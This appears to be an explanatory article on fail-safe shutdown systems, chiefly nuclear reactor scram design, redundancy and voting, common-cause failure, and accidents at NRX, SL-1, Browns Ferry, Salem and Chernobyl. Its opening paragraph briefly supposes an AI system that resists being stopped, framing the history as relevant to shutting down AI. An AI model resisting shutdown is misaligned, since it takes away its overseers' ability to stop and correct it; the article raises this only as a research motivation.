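# Fail-safe shutdown systems: nuclear reactors, the lessons of Chernobyl, and AI

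## What makes a shutdown fail-safe

A fail-safe shutdown system is equipment whose only job is to stop a hazardous process, built so that losing power, a signal or a part leaves the process in its safe state. Nuclear reactors have had such systems since the 1940s, and railways, chemical plants and oil platforms use similar ones. AI researchers are now asking whether anything comparable could stop an AI system, including one that resists being stopped.

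A shutdown is fail-safe mainly when the hazardous process depends on something that a failure takes away. The railway air brake is a familiar example. In the earliest version, the driver applied the brakes by sending compressed air down a pipe. A burst hose left the train without brakes, and nobody found out until the driver tried to stop. In George Westinghouse's later design, full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and when the pipe pressure drops, a valve on the car applies the brakes by letting the tank's air into the brake cylinder. If a coupling breaks and the hoses separate, both parts of the train brake. The driver also brakes by lowering the pipe pressure, so every station stop tests the same mechanism.

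A reactor can use gravity in the same way. Rods of a material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, hang above the core. The textbook chapter *Safety Systems* (2009) describes the Canadian CANDU design, in which each shutoff rod hangs on a cable over a pulley and an electric clutch keeps the cable from running out. If the current stops, the clutch releases and the rod falls, with a spring accelerating it over the first few feet. A blackout, a severed wire and a deliberate command therefore all shut down the reactor, which engineers call a scram or a trip. In American law, Criterion 23 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* covers this behaviour. As the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, summarises it, disconnection or loss of energy must put the protection system into a safe state, or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

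An important drawback of this arrangement is that faults in the holding equipment can also trigger a shutdown. *CEDM High Temperature Coil Stack/Gripper Coils*, a data sheet from the reactor maker Westinghouse, describes an electromagnet that tends to burn out early because it carries current continuously to hold a control rod fully out. When the coil fails, it releases its rod into a healthy reactor. This is the right way to fail, but it can cause a spurious trip, which is a shutdown when nothing was wrong with the reactor itself.

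A system is also fail-safe only against particular failures. The air brake protects against a parted hose, but not against a shunter forgetting to reopen the stopcock between two cars, because the drop in pressure then never reaches the cars behind the stopcock. Gravity can drop control rods into a reactor during a power cut, but a rod can still jam in a bent guide tube. In some boiling-water reactors the rods enter from below, so a rod that breaks loose can fall out of the core and increase the power. Designers of those reactors have to analyse that accident explicitly.

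People often call a falling rod "passive" because it needs no pump or motor. IAEA (2022), the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines a passive component more strictly, as one that depends on no external input such as actuation, mechanical movement or a supply of power. Pipes, vessels and walls qualify, and everything else is active. A shutoff rod is a mixed case by that standard. Gravity supplies the force, but something must still detect the trouble and release the clutch, and the rod must then travel several metres without snagging. The agency also cautions that "passivity is not synonymous with reliability", a caveat that Wikipedia's *Passive nuclear safety* reproduces. Designers partly allow for this by fitting more rods than a shutdown needs. The CANDU calculations assume that the two most effective rods fail to drop.

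### Redundancy and voting

Fail-safe wiring protects against a sensor that goes dead, but not against one that sticks at a normal reading, because from the control room the plant still looks healthy. The remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one component able to do the job, so that it still gets done if one fails. A reactor's protection system usually has three or four channels, each a chain of sensor, wiring and logic that ends in a single output. When the channels disagree, the system follows a voting rule, which with three channels is usually that any two can trip the reactor.

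Suppose each of the three channels misses a real signal 1 time in 100, independently of the others. The group misses the signal only if at least two channels do. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two miss is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99. The chance that all three miss is 0.01³. The total is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking in the tripped position in a given month, the same arithmetic gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a spurious trip that month.

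| Channels needed to trip | Misses a real signal | Spurious trip in the month |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Any two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of four | about 4 in 1,000,000 | about 6 in 10,000 |

The one-of-three rule is about 300 times less likely than two-of-three to miss a signal, but it shuts down a healthy plant about 100 times as often. After an unplanned trip, CANDU operators have roughly 20 minutes to restart the reactor before xenon, a neutron absorber that builds up in the fuel, makes a restart impossible for about 40 hours. Each trip also stresses the equipment.

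A less obvious and probably more serious problem, which *Safety Systems* warns about, is that operators become reluctant to use a safeguard when its action does severe economic harm, and may disable it if they fear that it will go off by mistake. Disabling a safeguard on purpose, to keep the plant running or to test it, is called a bypass. Early British gas-cooled reactors, for example, had a last-resort system that blew boron dust into the core, and nobody could ever have removed all of the dust. The rate of spurious trips therefore belongs in the safety case, since these trips can lead operators to disconnect a safeguard, which then can't work when it is needed.

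Voting also lets operators test a channel while the reactor runs, since one tripped channel does not stop the plant. Operators usually leave a broken channel tripped until it is repaired, so either of the other two can shut the reactor down on its own. On the figures above, that cuts the chance of a miss to 1 in 10,000 and raises the chance of a spurious trip to about 2 in 100. A fourth channel avoids this trade-off, because operators can take one out for maintenance and still have two-of-three voting. It adds about a third to the cost of instruments, upkeep and testing.

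### Why independence matters more than numbers

Every figure in the table depends on multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Two complete shutdown systems are independent if no shared part, signal, power supply or other cause could disable both. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. (The 5% is only an illustration.) Write *p* for the failure rate of one system and *c* for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is about

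*c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

which is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. That is some 50 times worse than one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. If a designer adds a third system that is open to the same shared cause, the second term all but vanishes and the total hardly moves. If the designer instead cuts the shared fraction from 5% to 1%, the total falls to about 1 in 100,000. Past the first backup, then, money spent on another copy does much less than money spent on finding out what the copies have in common.

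A common-cause failure is one in which a single event or error disables several safeguards at once. The IAEA glossary's examples include design and manufacturing deficiencies, mistakes in operation or maintenance, natural events, and knock-on effects from something else in the plant. In operating records from nuclear plants, the failures that disabled a whole group of components came mostly from human actions in design and operation, and less from bad manufacturing.

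One defence is to place shutdown systems far apart. A large fire can disable one system whatever the designer does, so CANDU designers put the second system's equipment a quarter to half of the way round the plant from the first. The separation is never perfect. The three channels of a system follow separate routes through the building, but their signals have to be combined for a vote, and *Safety Systems* concedes that a fire in the cabinet where this happens could disable all three. A shutdown system can also be linked to the ordinary control equipment. If both use the same instrument, one bad reading can cause an accident and keep the shutdown system from detecting it. Criterion 24 of the American rules therefore requires that, if a shared component fails, the remaining protection system still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence.

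The other defence is diversity, which means doing the same job by different physical or logical methods. A reactor can trip on high temperature as well as high pressure, so that if the pressure limit is misjudged, the temperature trip can still shut it down. It can also have two different ways of stopping the reaction, as modern CANDU plants do with falling rods and an injected liquid absorber. nuclearfaq.ca's *Safety and Liability*, a page of answers about Canadian reactors, lists diversity alongside redundancy, separation and protection against earthquakes and tornadoes. Diversity is not always possible, and it costs more than duplication because each kind of equipment needs its own design work and maintenance.

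Software makes all of this harder because three computers running the same program will give the same wrong answer to the same unexpected input, and a vote among them won't catch the error. By the 1990s the American regulator was worried enough about this to commission a method for finding such weaknesses in computer-based protection systems, which Preckshot (1994) set out in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. In Canadian practice, separate groups of engineers develop the software for the two shutdown systems, using different tools and platforms. It is hard to say how much this improves reliability because, according to the IAEA glossary, there is no generally recognised way to quantify software reliability.

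### Putting a number on "unbreakable"

No engineer can build an unbreakable shutdown system, so engineers specify a failure probability on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when it is needed. For a CANDU shutdown system, the Canadian limit is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, equivalent to being out of order for no more than about 8 hours a year. Operating experience suggests the actual figure is nearer 1 in 10,000. Other hazardous industries use the same kind of figure to sort their shutdown systems into bands.

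Designers can calculate much lower failure probabilities for a single system, but these are not usually accepted. One reason is the suspicion that some unknown common cause of failure limits how low the probability can go. The other is the amount of testing needed to confirm such figures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, which would take 58 years at one trial a week. For once in a million demands, the tester needs about 3 million trials. Nobody has test results on that scale, so a figure that low rests on an argument that failures are independent.

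Testing also matters because a standby system can break without anyone noticing. CANDU operators therefore release each shutoff rod about once a week and catch it before it enters the core. This test shows that the clutch releases and the rod is not stuck at the top, but not that the rod would go all the way down. Checking that requires a full drop, which operators save for the start of a long planned shutdown.

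### The physics a scram acts on

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission leads on average to exactly one more, power holds steady. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. It equals 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

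Nearly all the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they appear at once, but in uranium-235 about 0.65% come seconds or tens of seconds later, from the decay of fission fragments. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. With a reactivity of 0.001, power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7. Without the delayed neutrons, that growth would take about a tenth of a second in a typical water-cooled reactor. Engineers call the delayed fraction beta and use it as a unit of reactivity. At a reactivity of one beta, the prompt neutrons sustain the chain reaction by themselves, and power can then rise too fast for any mechanical rod to stop it.

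A scram has to be quick as well as certain. Delays add up as the signal reaches its limit, the electronics and relays respond, the clutch releases and the rod picks up speed. For the fastest accident in a CANDU reactor, the rods must begin to take effect within about a second.

The rods work because they are absorbers, materials such as boron or cadmium that capture neutrons without splitting. A moderator slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. Ordinary water, heavy water and graphite all serve as moderators, and the choice largely determines what happens when the cooling water boils. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when that water turns to steam. In most Western power reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, so boiling weakens the reaction and the coefficient is negative. Where the moderator is separate, as with the graphite at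 Chernobyl, it keeps slowing neutrons after the water has gone, and the water no longer captures any of them. The coefficient can then be positive, so that boiling raises the power, which causes more boiling. A negative coefficient can also cause problems. According to nuclearfaq.ca, a sudden collapse of the steam bubbles in a boiling-water reactor adds reactivity, and the shutdown system has to cope with that as well.

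Even after a perfect scram stops the chain reaction, the fuel keeps producing decay heat. This heat starts at about 6% of full power, and no absorber can stop it.

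## 1942–1985: reactors acquire a second, independent shutdown system

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had several ways to stop. Enrico Fermi's group built it from graphite and uranium and first ran it on 2 December 1942. Cadmium strips lay in slots through the pile, and any one of them could keep it below critical, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes two safety rods that stood outside the pile during operation. Weights pulled on them, and a magnet-operated catch held them back. A single circuit, the "SCRAM" line, controlled the release, and a break anywhere in it sent every rod into the pile. The safety rods took about two seconds to enter. Three neutron detectors each had a relay in the line, so any one of them could shut down the pile.

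Fermi's group also relied on people. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) describes another weighted rod that hung on a rope tied to the balcony, where the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three more men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Hilberry later said he "felt silly as hell" (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*). But an axe was a reasonable backup for this reactor, because the power doubled only about once a minute with all the cadmium out, and the first run ended at half a watt.

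Probably the first spurious trip also happened that morning. Just before lunch, an automatic rod slammed into the reactor because somebody had set its trip point too low. Accounts differ on what ended the successful afternoon run. Fermi credits the automatic safety device, while Allardice and Trapnell say he called for the hand-operated rod. The origin of the word "scram" is also disputed. According to a popular story, it is an acronym for Hilberry's job with the axe, but NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth* traces it to Volney Wilson, whose team built the circuit. Someone reportedly asked Wilson what you did after pushing the red button, and he answered, "You scram out of here."

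### The accident at NRX

NRX, a 30-megawatt research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, started up in 1947. It used heavy water as its moderator and ordinary water to cool the fuel. Its designers wanted to be able to stop the reaction in half a second, which was too fast for gravity, so they used compressed air to drive in the shutoff rods. *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952* (Lewis, 1953), the official account, describes 12 such rods, light steel tubes full of boron carbide. Seven in the core were enough to keep the reactor shut down. The air drove the rods halfway in within half a second. If the air failed, they were supposed to drop under their own weight in three to five seconds.

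The air piston made the rods fast, but it needed a very close fit, and a little rust or dirt could jam it. Breckon and Collins count 62 rod failures in the five years before the accident, about one a month, in *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors*, a paper for a 1962 symposium. Nobody had practised dropping the rods without air. Snell (2009) notes in *Case Studies*, a set of lecture slides, that the staff had always wrongly assumed the rods would fall by themselves.

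An interlock was also bypassed that day because its switches, beneath the reactor, kept getting wet and causing trouble. It should have prevented anyone from raising the first bank of four rods unless all the other rods were fully down. The operating supervisor had accepted the extra responsibility of working without it.

On the afternoon of 12 December 1952, the staff were preparing an experiment at very low power. Temporary hoses supplied some of the uranium fuel rods with a reduced flow of cooling water, which was enough for the experiment but not for higher power. An operator in the basement then opened three or four wrong valves in the air system, which blew several shutoff rods up out of the core. Red lights, each meaning that a rod was fully raised, came on at the control desk.

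The supervisor telephoned the operator to stop, went down himself and corrected the valves. The red lights went out, and he took this to mean that the rods had fallen all the way back. But the lights indicated only whether a rod was all the way up, and two or three rods had slipped just far enough to turn theirs off.

He then phoned the control room and asked his assistant to press buttons 4 and 1, when he had meant to say 4 and 3. Button 4 charged the rods with driving air. Button 3 seated the valves that kept the air in, and button 1 raised the bank of four rods. The assistant had to put down the telephone to reach both buttons, so the supervisor could not call him back. Four more rods went up and, since nobody had pressed button 3, the air that should have driven them down again leaked away. (Snell's slides put a physicist without full training at the desk. Lewis says that only the operating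 staff ran the controls.)

| Seconds after button 1 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Four rods rise, and the power begins to double about every 2 seconds |
| 20 | The assistant trips the reactor, but only one of the four rods falls, and slowly |
| 30 | At 17 megawatts, water boils in the poorly cooled fuel |
| 44 | The staff start dumping the heavy water |
| 49 | Power peaks, probably between 60 and 90 megawatts |
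| 68 | Power is back to a low level |

Lewis thinks the power would have levelled off at about 20 megawatts without the boiling. But NRX had a positive void coefficient, so when the water boiled away the reactivity jumped by at least 2 milli-k (1 milli-k, or mk, is a reactivity of 0.001). Some of the uranium melted.

The operators finally stopped the reactor by a different method, draining the heavy water into tanks below the core. This removes the moderator, without which the chain reaction stops. In 1952 a person had to decide to do this. The assistant superintendent gave the order 24 seconds after the failed trip, while one of the physicists was already reaching for the switch. Everyone in the room knew the procedure, partly because they had dumped the heavy water the day before for an experiment. After about a minute the assistant superintendent halted the dump because he was afraid that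 the falling pressure would crush the core vessel, then reconsidered and resumed it. The power was already down by then, but this is still an early example of someone hesitating over a shutdown because of what it might do to the plant.

Nobody was injured. About a million gallons of radioactive water collected in the basement, and the staff had to replace the core vessel.

### What Chalk River changed

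Lewis was sceptical of adding more safety devices, though this was the obvious response. He wrote that NRX already had a reputation for having 900 devices for shutting it down and one for starting it up, and that a few more might make the operators' work so complicated that they caused some other accident.

The engineers provided two different means of shutdown, each able to stop the reactor alone. By May 1956 they had replaced the air-driven rods with six that hung from cables and fell when an electric clutch released them, and had made the heavy-water dump automatic. Every trip now released the rods and opened six dump valves together. If any of these 12 units failed to act within two seconds, an alarm sounded. If a second unit also failed, the reactor could not restart until the superintendent unlocked it with a key.

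The new rods were deliberately slower. Manson (1965), in *Performance of the NRX Shut-Off Rods*, explains that the designers had concluded that no practical system could stop every conceivable accident, so they allowed a rod 0.7 seconds to get halfway in instead of 0.3. This let them use loose clearances, which made dirt much less likely to jam the rods. The trade looks like a good one, because the very fast rods had failed to go in.

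Between May 1956 and June 1965 the new rods shut down the reactor 1,624 times. Manson lists six occasions when a rod did not work properly, three of them while the reactor was already shut down. Only one came after a trip from normal operation, when a stray bolt held a rod six inches short of the bottom. This is an excellent record, but even if all 1,624 shutdowns succeeded, it would show with 95% confidence only that the set of rods fails less than about once in 540 demands.

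Breckon and Collins describe two other faults that the review found. Part of the original trip circuit signalled danger by closing contacts, so a power failure would have disabled it. The engineers rewired it to be fail-safe. Any single instrument fault could also stop the reactor, and NRX had been tripping 275 times a year. Trips fell to 63 in 1961, after engineers introduced two-out-of-three voting in 1958 and made other improvements.

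The staff also began keeping four rods raised while they changed the reactor's load during a shutdown, ready to fall if the core unexpectedly became critical. Keeping every rod in the core while people worked on the reactor had seemed natural, but a rod that is already in cannot be dropped. Lewis calculated that the new practice would have prevented a serious accident in 1952 even with rods as unreliable as the old ones.

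Canadian designers drew a wider lesson, that control and safety should be kept separate. According to Snell's slides, the NRX staff were using the shutoff rods to set up their experiment. They had six in the core so that they could raise the heavy water to the level they wanted, and the basement operator made the mistake while they were resetting the system to add a seventh. Rods that are also used for routine control get moved, adjusted and partly used up, and an error in that routine use can disable them as a safeguard. Most of the world's reactors still use the same rods to regulate power and to shut down the reactor, but CANDU reactors use their shutoff rods only for shutdown.

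### SL-1: when no shutdown is fast enough

On 3 January 1961 three men were reassembling the control-rod drives of SL-1, a small American military reactor in Idaho that was shut down for maintenance. One of them had to lift the central rod a few inches, but he pulled it out about 20 inches, for reasons nobody has established. According to Snell's timeline, the reactor became critical when the rod was 16.7 inches out, and the power peaked 120 milliseconds later. By the end the power was growing by a factor of 2.7 every 4 milliseconds. Steam threw the water above the core against the vessel's lid, and the vessel jumped and hit the ceiling. All three men died.

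A scram system that needs a second to act is too slow to stop an accident of this kind. The remedy is to design the core so that no single rod can make a shutdown reactor critical, which Snell's slides call the "single rod rule". The slides also list limits on how fast a rod can move, and physical feedback that cuts the reaction by itself as the fuel heats up.

### The two CANDU shutdown systems

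The NRX accident made Canadian designers distrust shutoff rods. Their early power reactors, NPD and Douglas Point, relied on dumping the heavy water, and Pickering A added only a few shutoff rods to the dump. As *Safety Systems* explains, dumping is very reliable but rather slow in a large core. It also removes the water around the fuel channels, and that water could carry away heat in an emergency. Starting with the Bruce A station in the late 1970s, CANDU reactors have had two complete fast shutdown systems in place of the dump.

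Shutdown System 1 is the set of spring-assisted rods, usually 26 or 28. Each drops through a perforated guide tube that keeps it from tipping or snagging. Shutdown System 2 injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate, a strong neutron absorber, into the heavy-water moderator. Fast-acting valves connect a tank of pressurised helium to several smaller tanks of solution, and the gas drives the liquid through perforated tubes into the core. No closed valve separates the solution from the moderator, because such a valve could stick. The gadolinium therefore slowly diffuses down the pipe towards the core, and operators occasionally have to flush it back.

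The two systems share very little that could fail. A jammed guide tube does not affect the injection, and a loss of helium does not affect the rods.

A large leak of cooling water determines how fast a shutdown system must act. CANDU reactors of this generation have a positive void coefficient, as NRX did, and after a major pipe break the escaping and boiling water adds about 4 mk of reactivity every second. The designers calculated that the centre of the fuel stays solid if the net reactivity remains below about 6 mk, which the break would add in 1.5 seconds. A shutdown system therefore has to start taking effect about one second after the break, then remove tens of mk per second to reverse the rise in power by 1.5 seconds. If the system acted too late, molten fuel could burst its pressure tube and then perhaps the neighbouring tubes, which would be in much the same condition.

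The 6 mk limit is also close to the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Snell's slides put the delayed neutron fraction at 5.8 mk for a CANDU core. But the surge in neutrons makes the leak easy to detect. Each system trips if the neutron level is too high or is growing too fast, and low coolant flow and high pressure in the containment building are slower signals.

A different, much slower accident determines how much reactivity a system must remove in total. During a restart after a long shutdown, the moderator contains dissolved absorber to replace the xenon that has decayed. If a fuel channel breaks inside the core then, coolant without absorber can displace the moderator, and the reactivity rises over several minutes. Designers check that the reactor would still be at least 5 mk below critical 15 minutes after the first clear signal, when they assume an operator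 can intervene. The rods remove about 70 mk and the injection more than 200 mk.

Each shutdown system has its own sensors and three channels of logic, and neither shares them with the computers that regulate power. Cables and detectors are harder to separate. Designers allow the instruments for power control and the rod system to be near each other, provided those for the injection system are on the opposite side of the reactor. Operators in the main control room must also be able to trigger the injection system, which connects the two groups of equipment. An optical link carries the signal one way, so an electrical fault in the control room cannot travel along it.

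The requirement that each system fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and the record of about once in 10,000, both depend on testing. Firing a whole system often enough to demonstrate those figures would keep the plant shut much of the time, so operators test the electronics separately from the hardware, and the hardware in stages. They partially drop each rod every week, which gives a reactor with 28 rods more than 1,400 rod tests a year. They also time each rod's fall to the point where they catch it, so they can notice if one is slowing down.

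An injection is harder to stop halfway. The valves are arranged so that testing one channel opens two of them without letting much solution into the core, but triggering any two channels together would fire the system. Operators can carry out a full injection before a long planned shutdown. These tests give good evidence about the parts, but much less about whether both shutdown systems could fail together.

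Firing the injection system costs money, and removing the gadolinium from the moderator takes almost two days. That is tolerable, but some older backups were much harsher. The Pool Test Reactor at Chalk River had a cupboard outside the reactor hall labelled "Boron for PTR". If the rods failed, somebody (*Safety Systems* suggests a graduate student) was to throw a bucket of boron into the pool. This small research reactor produced almost no power, so the consequences would have been modest. *Safety Systems* calls the boron dust in early British power reactors a "doomsday" system. Later British designs replaced the dust with boron balls, which staff could remove.

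Operators are reluctant to rely on a shutdown system that wrecks the plant, so engineers who make recovery easier also make operators more likely to connect the system and use it when it is needed.

### The American argument over failure to scram

American designers relied on one set of rods instead of adding a second fast system. Some plants also had a backup that pumped boron into the cooling water. Such a backup is usually slow because the boron has to flow to the core and build up throughout the coolant system.

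In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's safety advisers, argued that a common-cause failure could keep all the rods out of the core at once. He and others worried about an "anticipated transient without scram". An anticipated transient is a disturbance that a plant should expect during its life, such as a turbine trip or a loss of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. These events are harmless if the reactor scrams. If it does not, a pressurised-water reactor keeps making heat that it can no longer remove, and the pressure may exceed what the cooling system can withstand. In a boiling-water reactor, rising pressure collapses the steam bubbles, which increases the power further.

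Manufacturers and utilities replied that a complete failure was too unlikely to plan for, and they did not want to pay for equipment to handle one. Their protection systems had redundant channels and dozens of rods, and years of operation at American plants had not produced such a failure.

The strength of this argument depends on the probability meant by "unlikely". *Safety Systems* gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the usual American figure for a shutdown system, but adds that American plants do not test often enough during operation to establish it. If the figure is right and each plant has one serious transient a year, a fleet of 100 plants would expect a failure to scram about once a century. That rate is hardly negligible, whether or not it is acceptable. To defend a much lower figure, the industry had to show that nothing could disable many rods at once, and a clean operating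 record is weak evidence of that.

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, pressed the scram button at about 36% power to begin a routine shutdown. Of the 185 rods, 76 failed to go fully in, nearly all of them on one side of the core. In this type of reactor, water pressure drives each rod up from below, and the water on the far side of its piston drains into large pipes that the rods on each side of the core share. The pipes on the affected side already held water, so there was no room for more. The instruments meant to detect this water were in a separate tank, which had drained properly, so the operators got no warning. The rods that did go in brought the power down, but the operators needed several more attempts over about 15 minutes to insert the rest.

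The plant had a lot of redundancy, with 185 rods that each had their own drive, but a blocked or badly sloping drain stopped two-fifths of them from working properly. If the same fault had affected both sides during a real emergency, this redundancy would not have helped.

The next failure was in the electrical equipment at Salem 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey. Magnets hold up the reactor's control rods, and current reaches the magnets through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either breaker drops the rods. On 25 February 1983 the protection system signalled the breakers to open, and neither did. An operator tripped the reactor by hand less than half a minute later, and the rods fell. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed to open on an automatic signal three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator happened to press the manual trip at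 almost the same moment.

The automatic trip failed despite its textbook fail-safe design, which shows that "fail-safe" does not mean "reliable". The signal cut the current to a coil in each breaker, which should have released a latch. The current went off as intended, but the mechanism was worn and badly lubricated, and it stuck. The manual button also sent current to another coil, which successfully pushed the breaker open, even though it needed power. The two breakers were identical and equally poorly maintained, so the second breaker was almost no protection against the failure of the first. The regulator later required automatic trips at such plants to use both coils.

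In June 1984 the NRC settled the argument with a rule, 10 CFR 50.62. It required every pressurised-water reactor to have equipment that would start the emergency feedwater and shut off the turbine if a scram failed. This equipment had to be separate from the ordinary trip system and different in kind. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants also needed a different way of cutting power to the rods. Westinghouse plants did not, because their calculated pressure rise was smaller.

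Boiling-water reactors needed a different set of signals and valves for driving in the rods, a boron injection system of a specified capacity, and an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core. Stopping those pumps lets more of the water boil, which lowers the power and gives the boron time to work.

The rule made American plants less dependent on any one breaker or relay. They still lacked a second fast shutdown system like the one in CANDU plants, because the alternative scram systems the rule required moved the same rods. If the rods jammed, an American operator would have to rely on boron, which acts much more slowly.

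## 1986: how Chernobyl's emergency shutdown raised the power

The Soviet RBMK reactor, like most American reactors, depended on a single set of rods to stop the chain reaction. On 26 April 1986 an operator at unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button, and about ten seconds later the core was bursting apart. The rods started to move when they should have, unlike at Browns Ferry and Salem, but in the state the reactor was in, their first movement added reactivity instead of removing it. Engineers call this the positive scram effect.

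The standard account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote after new information about the reactor came out. It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The other is by a working group that included the directors of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design and physics, so its members had more reason to defend the reactor.

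### Why boiling raised the power

An RBMK uses a stack of graphite blocks as its moderator. At Chernobyl 4 the core was 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across, and at full power it produced 3,200 megawatts of heat. About 1,660 vertical tubes of uranium fuel ran through the stack, and water boiled as it flowed up past the fuel. The water mainly absorbed neutrons, so boiling raised the reactivity.

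The size of this effect depended on what else in the core was absorbing neutrons. A new RBMK started with about 240 fixed absorbers among its fuel tubes because fresh fuel is very reactive. In that state, losing all the water would lower the reactivity by about 2 beta. As the fuel burned, the staff removed the absorbers, and the water accounted for a larger share of the absorption. Once the reactor reached normal refuelling, losing all the water would raise the reactivity by 4 or 5 beta. A single beta is enough for prompt neutrons to sustain the chain reaction by themselves. Unit 4 had one fixed absorber left at the time of the accident.

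The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would first add 2 beta of reactivity and then make the reactivity negative, shutting the reactor down, so they did not study how the rods would stop it after a leak. Measurements at Leningrad 1, the first reactor of the series, should have led them to reconsider. As the number of fixed absorbers there fell from 211 to 32, the void effect rose from −0.22 beta to +5.1 beta. At about +5 beta, the power could tilt sideways within three minutes, which made the reactor hard to control.

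In normal operation, a quick rise in power still lowered the reactivity overall despite the boiling, mainly because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. But all the measurements of this overall effect came from reactors running above half power, and the Shteynberg commission found no calculations for lower levels. During the accident, at about 6% of full power, a rise in power increased the reactivity overall.

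### One slow set of rods

The reactor had 211 control rods, and all but a few short ones entered from above. Each moved through its own narrow channel of cooling water, which slowed it like the fluid in a shock absorber. A rod took 18 seconds to go from the top of the core to the bottom. The shutdown rods in a CANDU reactor had to start taking effect within about a second.

The designers labelled 24 of the rods as emergency rods, but these were no faster than the others, and the staff could easily swap one for an ordinary control rod. An early design from 1965 had 68 emergency rods, and its absorbers covered the full 7 metres of the core. In the finished reactor, most absorbers were 5 metres long.

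The slowness was partly deliberate. According to a design document quoted by the Shteynberg commission, RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids, so a sudden complete shutdown was unacceptable. After most faults, the system would reduce the power in a controlled way, and it would drop every rod only if the plant lost all its electricity. The designers had built the familiar reluctance to trip a plant into the shutdown system itself.

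Operators used the same rods to set the total power and to even it out across the core, and the position of the rods also changed the void coefficient. INSAG's members thought these jobs could conflict, and on the night of the accident they did. To keep the reactor running, the operators had to pull out almost every rod, which made the rods nearly useless for stopping it. A separate set of shutdown rods, like the one in CANDU plants, would have avoided this.

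Operators could also bypass automatic trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances.

### How the rods added reactivity

Most of the rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorber. Without it, water would fill the channel whenever a rod was withdrawn, and water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. The displacer therefore increased the effect of inserting or withdrawing a rod. But it was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

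When the rod starts down, three things change in its channel.

| Part of the channel | What was there | What replaces it | Effect on reactivity there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the core | Water | Absorber | Falls |
| Upper end of the displacer | Graphite | Water | Falls a little |
| Bottom of the core | Water | Graphite | Rises |

The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push the last of the water out of the bottom of the core. By then the absorber had covered only the top 1.25 metres.

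Whether the reactor as a whole gains or loses reactivity depends on where the neutrons are. An absorber does little where there are few neutrons, such as at the very top of a core, where many escape. If most of the neutrons are near the top but below the edge, the absorber soon reaches them and outweighs the graphite. The graphite has more effect if the lower core also has a strong peak in neutron density.

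Power at the bottom of an RBMK core could also rise uncontrollably, independently of the rest. The core was so large that distant parts barely affected each other, and in some conditions a slice only 0.7 metres high could sustain a chain reaction. Just before the accident, xenon in the middle of the core had almost separated the upper half from the lower half, so an absorber entering at the top could do very little to stop a surge at the bottom. Later calculations put the surge about 2 metres above the floor of the core. An absorber's tip would have had to travel 5 metres to reach it, which takes more than 12 seconds.

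Redundancy made this worse, because every fully withdrawn rod with a displacer added reactivity to the lower core at the same moment. In the first few seconds, a rod that jammed at the top would have done less harm than one that moved. The rods were also fail-safe in the ordinary sense, since a loss of power would send them into the core. Such a design relies on the assumption that moving towards the shutdown position always makes the reactor safer, which was not always true in an RBMK.

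A rod already 1.25 metres into the core did not have this problem, because its graphite had reached the bottom and lowering the rod further added absorber. The danger therefore depended on how many rods were all the way out.

### The reactivity margin

Operators had a number related to this danger, the operating reactivity margin. It is the reactivity the core would gain if every rod came out, measured in units of one standard rod. A margin of 30 means the rods in the core suppress as much reactivity as 30 fully inserted ones. The rules called for a margin of 26 to 30 at full power. Staff needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor below 26, and at 15 they had to shut it down immediately.

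Researchers calculated after the accident how the emergency shutdown would have worked at different margins.

| Margin | Result of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly negative reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Less than 1 beta of negative reactivity in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Positive reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The same equipment could thus shut the reactor down or raise its power, depending on how the operators had been running it. A single probability of failure on demand would have hidden this dependence. Any number of successful shutdowns at a margin of 30 would have provided almost no evidence about whether a shutdown at 7 would work.

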